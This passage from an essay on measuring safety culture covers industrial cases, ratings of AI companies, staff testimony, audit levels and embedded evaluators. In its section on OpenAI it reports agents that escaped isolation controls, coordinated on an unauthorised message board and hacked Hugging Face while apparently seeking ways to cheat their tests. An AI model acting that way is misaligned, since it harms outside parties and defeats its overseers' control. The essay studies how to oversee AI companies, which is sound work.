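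Antonsen, in *Assessing safety culture*, compared the survey with two investigations of the blowout, and found that they described very different organisations. The regulator's investigators reported poor risk assessments, too little involvement by managers and a failure to follow the company's own rules. The operator, Statoil, found weaknesses in "organisation, management, systems and work processes", according to Equinor's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005). (Equinor is Statoil's current name.)

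But the survey may have been less wrong than it looks. The regulator identified 28 breaches of its requirements, and 21 happened on land, during planning. A survey of people on the platform was unlikely to reveal those. The regulator also praised the commitment of those who stayed to fight the blowout, so the platform's staff may have deserved some of their good score. Statoil took over the platform in 2003, the year of the survey, and the planners' habits may have changed afterwards.

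*‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, by Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), describes a similar case. The researchers surveyed a Dutch air force helicopter squadron in September 2013. For each of 28 subjects, respondents chose which of five descriptions, presented in random order, best matched their workplace. Each description represented a step on a ladder from the worst safety culture to the best. A few weeks later, a crew taxiing after a training mission hit a light post with the helicopter's rotor blades. The squadron had rated itself highly for openness, but investigators found that the co-pilot had noticed the post and decided not to mention it.

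The paper's title claims too much. To show that good scores predict accidents, the researchers would have needed to compare many squadrons, but they studied only one, where 31 of 76 people answered the survey. Both this study and Antonsen's also started from an accident, and good scores followed by a year without accidents are unlikely to be written up. The squadron's survey did contain a warning. When asked what happens after someone files a safety report, 39% of respondents said that nothing changes, which was the most common answer. The investigators then found that the air force had had a similar accident three years earlier.

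Antonsen argued that when a survey and an investigation disagree, the investigation is probably more accurate because it is more thorough. But investigators know the outcome, which exposes them to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was easier to foresee than it was. For example, the helicopter crew had rejected a parking spot that seemed too tight and picked another. An observer might have praised their judgement if they had parked safely, but after they crashed, their freedom to decide became part of the explanation.

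### Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, maintenance workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. Acid from leaking nozzles had eaten into the metal. The hole did not cause an accident, but GAO, Congress's audit agency, called it the most serious safety issue facing the US nuclear power industry since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

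*Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* recounts that in 1993 the industry concluded such extensive corrosion was unlikely because operators would notice the leaks first, and the NRC agreed. Later the NRC let Davis-Besse postpone shutting down for a crack inspection. A task force concluded afterwards that the damage had been preventable. Its reasons, listed in *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, include the owner's failure to give safety issues proper attention and the NRC's failure to use available information when it assessed the plant's performance.

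The 1993 conclusion was a technical judgement about reactors in general, not a rating of Davis-Besse's culture, so the case is weaker evidence against culture assessments than Snorre Alpha is. It does show that a regulator with legal powers and access to a plant can miss a serious problem there for years. The owner agreed to an independent evaluation of the plant's safety culture only as part of its plan to restart the reactor. *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (Performance, Safety, and Health Associates, 2003) appeared after everyone involved knew about the hole, so it could not test whether the same methods would have revealed a problem beforehand.

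### Why disasters are harder to predict than injuries

If each of the 63 nuclear sites had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster every year, there would be about one disaster every 16 years, and researchers would have to wait centuries for enough disasters to compare careful plants with careless ones. Aviation has the same problem. Lofquist quotes a 2005 report in which Norway's accident investigators found that the country's air transport had a high level of safety, but warned that this was hard to measure with so few accidents.

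Injuries are common enough to count, but the Baker Panel pointed out that they are a poor guide to process safety. An explosion usually requires several safeguards to fail, often because of decisions people made months earlier in an office. *Assessing safety culture* (Wright, Canham and Watson, 2017), written by consultants in this field, advises clients to define which kind of safety they are assessing, since a good rating for one need not mean a good rating for the other. Beus and colleagues found only two small samples in which researchers had surveyed a group first and then counted only its more serious injuries. The correlation was −0.08, which is close to zero, but two samples are too few to establish whether surveys predict serious injuries.

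In the nuclear study, worker accidents were the only measure not significantly correlated with the overall score in either year, though the next-year correlation of −0.25 was almost as large as some of the significant ones. Morrow and colleagues considered accidents less relevant to culture than the other measures. Injury rates would be even less useful at an AI company, where few employees are injured at work.

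### Answers that everyone knows are right

Staff can often tell which answer their employer wants, and a company can coach them. If everyone gives that answer, all the scores are high and the survey no longer separates good companies from bad ones. This can happen without any coaching. In the nuclear survey, one group of questions covered personal responsibility, with statements such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns". The average answer was 6.54 out of 7, and this group was the least useful for predicting how a plant performed. Asking whether other people at the plant questioned what they saw was much more useful.

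A company could also raise its average score by surveying more managers. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* found the same gap between managers and workers almost everywhere that was found at BP's refineries. Reviewers can make coaching harder by asking for specific cases, especially if they ask several people the same question separately and compare the answers.

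### Does "culture" blame the wrong people?

Some critics object to the idea of safety culture itself. Susan Silbey, a sociologist at MIT, argued in 2009 that people who talk about safety culture tend to explain accidents by individuals' attitudes and neglect conflicts of interest and inequalities of power. An operator may care about safety and still be unable to stop production. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has studied several industrial disasters, argues that an organisation's structure creates its culture. On this view, a company that wants people to care about safety should change whom its safety managers report to and what it pays bonuses for.

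The gas blowout on the Snorre Alpha platform is a good example for the critics. The platform's chief safety delegate compared it to a supercharged car, driven flat out with too little maintenance, and blamed its two previous owners as well as Statoil. *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery* (Wackers and Coeckelbergh, 2008) traces the conditions for the blowout to a culture of optimising business performance. This explanation also refers to culture, but the people with power over budgets and schedules were not the ones mixing drilling mud on the platform that night.

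Blaming culture can also do harm. Norway introduced the idea of safety culture into its petroleum regulations in 2001. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015) warns that when investigators blame widespread rule-breaking on a poor culture, they may stop too early in looking for why people broke the rules. Companies may have responded to such findings by enforcing the rules more strictly, which doesn't help if people were breaking them because the schedule was impossible.

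The best reply is that reviewers can examine a company's structure as well as its employees' attitudes. The Baker Panel read BP's bonus rules, and the panel on Boeing found out whom engineers actually reported to. If safety culture means how much weight safety gets when it conflicts with other goals, rules about pay and authority are some of the best evidence of it. However, the correlations above come from survey answers, so they don't show that a reviewer can predict accidents from bonus rules or reporting lines. The case for examining structure rests mostly on investigations of past disasters, which are prone to hindsight bias.

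### Do the methods carry over to AI?

David Manheim, who works on AI policy, argued in 2023 that AI companies lack much of what sustains a safety culture in other industries. Refinery workers risk burning themselves when they take shortcuts, and they see enough small accidents to stay alert. Manheim thinks most AI risks, by contrast, are rare, lie in the future or fall mainly on people outside the company. Other industries also use routines such as checklists and drills to keep workers mindful of safety, but these address present hazards and don't suit most AI risks. People in AI also disagree about what the main risks are.

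Manheim's argument about building a safety culture also matters for measuring one. An inspector at a nuclear plant can watch whether operators follow a procedure properly, and researchers can compare survey scores with shutdowns. AI companies have few routines and few accidents, so a reviewer has less to observe and no obvious way to check whether the assessment was right.

The part about accidents is less true than it was. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) by mid-October 2026. Researchers could use minor incidents like these the way nuclear researchers use unplanned shutdowns, because they are more frequent than disasters and may have some of the same causes. They also give reviewers real cases to follow.

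A simple count of published incidents would be misleading, because the company that publishes the most may be the most honest or may just have the most agents at work. Reviewers would need every company to record the same kinds of incident, published or not, along with how much it uses its agents. Even with those records, a study would need about 130 organisations to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.24, and there are far fewer frontier AI developers than that.

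Comparing teams would be more practical. A reviewer could ask every team at several companies the same questions in January, then count each team's incidents until June. This might show whether the survey predicts small failures, but not whether it predicts catastrophic ones, because a team whose agents rarely misbehave could still release a model that helps someone attack a power grid.

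## What does public evidence show about safety culture at AI companies?

Without a company's cooperation, outsiders can't survey its teams or read its incident logs, so they rely mostly on the documents it publishes and what staff say after they leave. Two non-profits have scored companies on these documents. The scores are a fair guide to what companies are willing to promise, but they can be badly wrong about how companies behave. The clearest example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now SpaceXAI), which came second for culture in one rating and failed on governance in the other.

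### SaferAI's culture scores

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will identify and manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve published by then against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling, Murray and colleagues did the study for SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management.

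Culture makes up 10% of the governance score, which is itself a quarter of the total, so it counts for only 2.5% overall. Anthropic got 63% for culture and Meta got 3%, but this difference moves their overall scores apart by just 1.5 percentage points. Anyone interested in culture therefore has to look up the separate score, which is the average of three equal parts:

- **Tone from the top** is how clearly the company commits itself to managing risk.
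- **Risk culture** is how far attention to risk is part of ordinary work.
- **Speak-up culture** means conditions in which staff raise concerns without fearing for their jobs or prospects. Here it comes down to the reporting channels and protections that the framework promises.

| Company | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speak-up culture | Culture score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% | 63% |
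| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% | 58% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 90% | 47% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 75% | 10% | 37% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% | 75% | 32% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% | 12% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% | 12% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Best score on each part | 50% | 75% | 90% | 72% |

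Points for tone were easy to earn. xAI earned its 50% with passages such as one stating that it "seriously considers safety and security", and Amazon earned the same for saying it aims not to expose capabilities that could create severe risks. As INSAG expected, any manager will claim to have the right attitude, so a criterion that rewards the claim cannot identify those who mean it.

NVIDIA got the highest score for risk culture because its framework describes regular safety drills and interviews with engineering teams about early signs of risk. Anthropic got 50% for compulsory training in information security, which is only one part of safety. xAI got 50% partly for saying that it might survey employees, but the survey would ask what they think about future developments in AI, not whether they feel able to object to a release.

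Companies get higher speak-up scores for more specific promises. Anthropic scored 90%. Its framework lets staff report breaches anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the framework, and promises a policy against retaliation and a route to the board for complaints about that officer. It also rules out non-disparagement clauses (contract terms against criticising the company) that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, also scored 90%, though SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. Half of the twelve companies scored zero.

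A company that copied the best text on each part would score 72%, nine points more than Anthropic. Anthropic has or shares the top score on tone and speaking up, so it could close the gap by adding something like NVIDIA's passages on drills and interviews. The gap is much wider for governance as a whole, where Anthropic scores 49% and the combined best practices score 75%. Neither gap measures how much safer anyone would be, and Anthropic could gain the nine points by publishing such passages without holding any drills.

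Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored only the frameworks, taken at face value. A careful company that writes little can therefore score below a careless one that writes well. They point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (another name for a system card), although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. The frameworks also change. Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026 with one that dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally.

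Some criteria outside the culture section arguably reveal more about culture, because they concern whose view prevails in a disagreement. OpenAI scored 90% for having a Safety Advisory Group that reviews risks and makes recommendations. But its framework also allows OpenAI's leaders to make decisions without the group, and the company scored only 50% for having people who can challenge management. A company can earn credit on these criteria by describing a post or committee, whether or not the person in the post has ever stopped anything.

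### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on more kinds of evidence. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The index's Summer 2026 edition, published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, current harms, and governance and accountability.

The institute's staff gathered public material up to 3 June, including company policies, system cards, test results and news reports. In April they sent each company a 35-question survey, with sections on whistleblowing, outside testing, the company's own use of its models, and safety teams. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

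A panel of seven then graded the evidence. Six are academics, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the seventh founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Panellists graded only domains close to their expertise, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the panellists agreed on Anthropic's B for governance or whether some gave it an A and others a C.

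| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Governance, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C− |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

Only Meta's overall grade rose. OpenAI's is listed as a C in the results table but a C+ in the accompanying text, so it may not have fallen. Some of the other grades may have changed because the institute changed its assessment. It added a panellist and, in the domain for current harms, two indicators on serious safety incidents and military use. xAI got an F in that domain, where reviewers cited reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of minors. Those reports are a good reason for a low grade, but a fall in the overall grade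 does not show that xAI's internal culture got worse between December and June.

Several indicators touch on culture or leadership:

- Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. They cover how much of its policy a company publishes, how good the policy is, and the company's record when staff have raised concerns.
- The fourth, company structure and mandate, covers whether the company's legal set-up puts safety ahead of profit.
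- Risk governance, in the domain for safety frameworks, includes who is responsible for each risk and whether the company has a "safety-oriented culture".
- An indicator on extreme risks covers whether leaders acknowledge catastrophic dangers in public.

The Future of Life Institute's indicator on a company's record comes closest to safety culture as inspectors in other industries understand it. The institute looks for evidence on past cases, gagging clauses, leaks, safety-related departures and leaders' reactions to dissent. It tells panellists to give events from the past two years twice the weight of older ones. Its notes on good practice include an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

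None of the nine company entries contains such a survey. The standard is also fairly lenient, since it would allow up to 30% of staff to disagree, which is above the Baker Panel's 25% mark for particular concern.

### Words, survey answers or conduct?

Five companies appear in both ratings. Without xAI, SaferAI's culture scores and the institute's governance grades put the other four in the same order, with Anthropic first, then OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. This agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent ratings would provide, because both groups read many of the same published policies. The institute also used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety frameworks domain, though its own panel did the grading.

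xAI is where the two ratings come apart. Its framework contains enough good sentences for a culture score of 58%, but the institute's reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 25% for speak-up culture because its framework does not promise to protect people who report concerns. OpenAI does make that promise in a separate public policy, for which the Future of Life Institute gave it full marks for protection against retaliation.

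The institute's grades also depend on whether a company answers its questions. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, yet it scored 5.6 out of 10 for the quality of its policy, almost level with Anthropic's 5.7, largely because Google described the policy in the survey. The institute gave zero where it had no information, so a low score can mean either a bad policy or an unanswered question. Completing the survey is also a separate indicator, so a company that cooperates gains twice. Refusing to answer is some evidence of how open a company is, but the institute cannot verify the answers it gets and has to assume they are true.

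A company's conduct does affect its grade. Google's whistleblowing policy scored about as well as Anthropic's, but Google DeepMind got a C− for governance while Anthropic got a B. Reviewers cited, among other reasons, Google's record of retaliation complaints and staff dissent over military contracts. They also found that OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba had not followed their own policies.

However, the evidence on conduct is uneven. Google DeepMind's entry includes an AI engineer's claim that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military work for Israel, which Google disputes. It also includes a whistleblowing claim by a Google sales employee, which a judge dismissed, and a complaint by a former Google Cloud director about a supervisor's behaviour. Neither of these last two cases reveals much about DeepMind's safety teams.

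OpenAI's entry records that in January 2026 the company dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI attributed the dismissal to an allegation of discrimination. Outsiders without access to personnel records cannot tell whether the executive's objection played any part.

A lack of reported cases is just as hard to interpret. The institute found no public record of whistleblowing or retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and no new cases at Anthropic since the summer 2025 edition. This could mean that nobody at these companies suffered for speaking up, that nobody dared to speak up, or that no journalist was looking. The panellists disagreed about how to treat the three companies with no record at all.

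The Future of Life Institute admits that it may undervalue safety culture by focusing on practices it can document. It also concludes in its report that companies' stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". A reviewer can still use both ratings as a list of promises to check. For example, Anthropic's promise about non-disparagement terms is specific enough that a single contract could show the company had broken it.

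### What departing staff have said

People who have worked at a company can describe what its documents leave out. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making AI systems follow human intentions, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety culture had come second to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). That month, OpenAI broke up the team he had jointly led. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left shortly before Leike, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI, and that the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish.

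These accounts are now more than two years old. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a research team on safeguards at Anthropic, published his resignation letter to colleagues. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". This resembles the gap Argyris described between stated values and values in use, and it comes from a senior insider at the company with the best scores in both ratings. But Sharma did not say exactly why he was leaving. Tech Brew (2026) reported that his letter also mentioned a wish to study poetry and constant pressure to set aside what matters most. A reviewer could ask Anthropic's staff for examples of this pressure, but could not conclude much from the letter alone.

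The same week, researcher Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. She feared that commercial incentives would lead the company to break its promises to label adverts and keep them from influencing answers. Outsiders can check this prediction because it is specific. Entrepreneur also mentioned two xAI co-founders who had quit within 24 hours of each other, and presented all these exits as a sign of tension between safety and revenue. Co-founders leave companies for many reasons, so a reviewer should not count them as critics unless they say so.

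The most detailed recent criticism is *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, an essay in The Atlantic by David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026. Robinson had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. This work put him in an unusually good position to compare what OpenAI published with what its staff knew.

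Robinson argued that OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him blaming a culture of "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He mainly criticized "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. According to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*, he wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error. Those industries do not always meet this standard either, as Davis-Besse and Boeing show.

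He cited real failures. In July 2026 an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and more recently a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. These incidents show that OpenAI's safeguards failed, but to show that its culture was responsible, a reviewer would need to know whether anyone had warned of the problems beforehand, who decided to carry on, and why. Most of what the press quoted from the essay is about pace and attitude rather than these questions.

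OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. It also said "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". If so, it could name the models and say how long each delay lasted and whether safety staff had asked for it. A record of costly delays would be good evidence against Robinson's account.

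Before he resigned, OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use within the company, which supports his description of a company that deploys first and checks later. But no other company had disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, so OpenAI's competitors may do the same or worse.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

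Robinson himself called his resignation "something of a cliché", and such public resignations are familiar partly because critics have more reason to speak. Someone who leaves an AI company satisfied with its safety work is unlikely to write an essay about it, and a newspaper would be unlikely to print one. Staff who disagree with a company's direction are also more likely to leave. Public testimony therefore overrepresents critics and makes leavers seem unhappier than they are.

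Other pressures keep critics quiet. Many employees own shares in the company, so they may lose money if their criticism lowers its value. Some have also signed agreements not to disparage it. Kokotajlo refused to sign one when he left OpenAI, even though he expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Most people would find that hard, and the public is unlikely to hear criticism from those who sign.

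Former employees can face penalties for speaking publicly after signing a non-disparagement agreement. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir. The ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Mint reported that shortly before Robinson left, OpenAI dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. The dismissals may have been justified, but they could make colleagues more nervous about talking to outsiders.

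These effects do not cancel out, and they may differ from one company to another. Suppose 40 safety staff leave each of two companies. At the first, 10 have serious concerns and four of them say so publicly, because they have little to lose. At the second, 30 have serious concerns, but speaking could cost them their shares, so only two do. The first company has twice as many public critics and a third as many worried leavers. (How many people leave is a separate matter, and depends partly on what competitors offer them.)

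Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, so a lack of criticism from former employees is somewhat better evidence of a good safety culture there than it would be at a company that enforces such clauses. It is still not strong evidence, because former employees may stay quiet to protect the value of their shares or because they have friends at the company.

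Legal terms may also affect what critics say. A person bound by confidentiality can usually describe a mood or a general worry more safely than a particular meeting. This might be why public testimony is much more often about values and pace than about who overruled whom. Vague criticism could come from someone who has no specific evidence or from someone who is not allowed to share it.

Reviewers should also avoid counting the same testimony twice. A dozen news stories about Robinson's essay are still one person's account. Kokotajlo told Fortune that he suspected other departing colleagues shared his concerns, but he could not speak for all of them, so reviewers should not count those colleagues as additional witnesses on the basis of his statement.

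Interviewing many people, including some who stayed, reduces these problems. A journalist can then compare independent accounts of the same event, which isn't possible with a single resignation letter. In May 2025 The Atlantic published an article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees, including executives, according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*. The article reports that before the board briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, he had seemingly been trying to get around safety processes to save time, and the board had learned of a breach in the procedures of the company's Deployment Safety Board.

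Even so, 90 people who agreed to talk are not a random sample of OpenAI's staff. Readers of the article cannot know how many refused or what they would have said. To correct for this, a reviewer could list everyone who left a company's safety teams in a given period, approach all of them, and publish how many agreed to talk.

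## What can reviewers working inside an AI company see?

An embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer who works inside the company for weeks or longer, may be able to check people's accounts against the company's own records, which a journalist can't do even after interviewing 90 people. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let such evaluators in, on very different terms. The agreements mostly concern how AI models behave, and no reported term covers hiring, promotion or the choice of leaders. An evaluator with enough access could still learn a good deal about how the company makes decisions.

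### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit of an AI company can give. At the lowest level, auditors largely rely on what the company tells them, and at the highest they assume that the company may be trying to deceive them.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | Evidence about the organisation | Can detect | Can't detect |
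|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Written statements, an organisation chart, interviews with key staff about reporting lines | Glaring gaps between policies and documents; dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Records of decisions, information on past incidents, interviews with safety, security, policy and product staff | Carelessness; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; long-running concealment |
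| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any process or decision, all relevant staff, internal messages about safety, a safety culture assessment | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Full access for several separately chosen teams, surprise inspections, rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

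The costs are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues thought that auditors could already work at AAL-1, and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They considered AAL-4 infeasible at the time and AAL-3 very difficult, though possibly achievable by early 2027 if significant investment began soon. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in companies adopting the idea.

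A safety culture assessment appears only at AAL-3, which is difficult mostly for technical reasons. For example, auditors would need full access to every model and a reliable way to account for the company's computing power. A safety culture assessment needs neither. The expert panel on Boeing finished its review in 11 months, and an AI company could commission a similar review now.

Auditors at AAL-2 would pick up some evidence about culture anyway. They would read escalation logs, which record concerns that staff raised with more senior people, and ask staff in several departments how the company makes decisions in practice. Brundage and colleagues mention that such interviews may reveal a habit of cutting corners in particular areas. They also argue that auditors need to know who wrote a document and what incentives the writer had before deciding how far to trust it.

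Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a company by a single product. Auditors might find that the company's best-known model is well controlled but miss a riskier one that only employees use. Six months after this warning was published, a model of that kind caused a serious incident at OpenAI.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, running them as agents with reduced safeguards. OpenAI (2026) later acknowledged that the models had bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet and had broken into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, an AI hosting company. The main model involved was for internal use only.

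METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking for clues about how to cheat on their tests. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to realise that its own models had carried out the hack. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. METR called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, and OpenAI agreed to work with it on this one.

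On 29 July they settled on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal what they were doing. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the bad behaviour.

OpenAI first offered two days on site to three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit. They started with about 285 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. When the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. On the last visit it gave them a broader set of 1,196 records, and they revised their report substantially.

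The three reviewers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on the company to retrieve the data. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth. There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. METR warned that these agents had made errors and probably made others that nobody caught.

A few dates in METR's report raise the best questions about safety culture. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to an internal store of software. On 4 July their activity caused an outage, and a security investigation began the next day. OpenAI paused some tests while it dealt with the vulnerability, then approved a restart on 7 July. Agents set up the main message board on 8 July, and by 11 July hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face.

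So someone at OpenAI decided it was safe to restart two days after the security investigation began. An inspector who follows a case from the first report to the final decision, as the NRC's inspectors can, would ask who decided this, what they knew and whether anyone had wanted to wait longer. None of the seven questions covered these points. The review also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its plans to prevent a repeat and whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI published its own report, but checking it was not part of METR's job.

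The terms also limited the inquiry's independence. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It could describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond the removals noted in the text.

METR wrote that it needs good working relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledged that these considerations had affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. NRC inspectors have less reason to worry about this, because they don't need an invitation to return.

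The inquiry falls below even AAL-1 in length. The investigators did see raw records of the models' reasoning from a live internal investigation, which is more than many longer reviews get, but only for one incident.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought every frontier AI developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. In September, he promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access" to Anthropic. They would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

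Checking whether a company keeps its commitments is much closer to reviewing its safety culture than testing a model is. The comparison with banks is less convincing, because DNB, the Dutch central bank, examines banks on its own initiative, whereas Anthropic chose its evaluators and negotiated the terms with them.

Those negotiations were difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. On 15 October it announced a system with three tiers:

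- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, the biology non-profit, started here with a review of one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.
- Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require them to remove some details, but they can challenge this in public.
- Evaluators in the third tier have similar publication rights and roughly the access of an employee. METR was the first organisation to reach it.

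Six METR employees received Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to what the company's own risk assessment teams have. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on similar risks. METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them.

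This is a change from earlier in 2026, when METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report and Anthropic could veto the whole review. A reviewer with access to internal tools can also look for evidence that nobody thought to send. For example, if a company has publicly reported that a safety team approved a release, the reviewer may be able to find the team's own discussion of it and see how many people had doubts.

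Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture (basic design) of Anthropic's models remain off limits to METR. The restriction on architecture could matter for assessing safety culture. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes a dispute at OpenAI about possible new architectures that might make models more capable but harder to understand or control. If Anthropic's staff had a similar argument, METR might not be able to see what it was about, even though the company would be choosing between capability and safety.

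Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. METR's six have to read a large company's internal documents and design their own tests. Krell expects them to find real problems in the areas they examine and to miss others. Rotation also matters because people who share an office for years may start to see things as their colleagues do.

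METR's position at Anthropic is better than AAL-2 in some respects, because the access is meant to be ongoing and Anthropic's staff are free to share a lot. It falls short of AAL-3, under which several organisations would examine the company over multiple years, have the authority to look into any decision, and receive no pay from the company.

Accenture has a limited role. Its AI business, Faculty, is due to evaluate Anthropic's models, try to make them misbehave and assess whether they behave as intended. In October Reuters reported that Anthropic's partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights than METR's. Accenture's commercial ties to Anthropic would be a bigger problem if Anthropic relied on Accenture to judge the company as a whole.

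### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had responded to Amodei by promising that his company would also give evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, which it described as a first phase. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes the terms at length:

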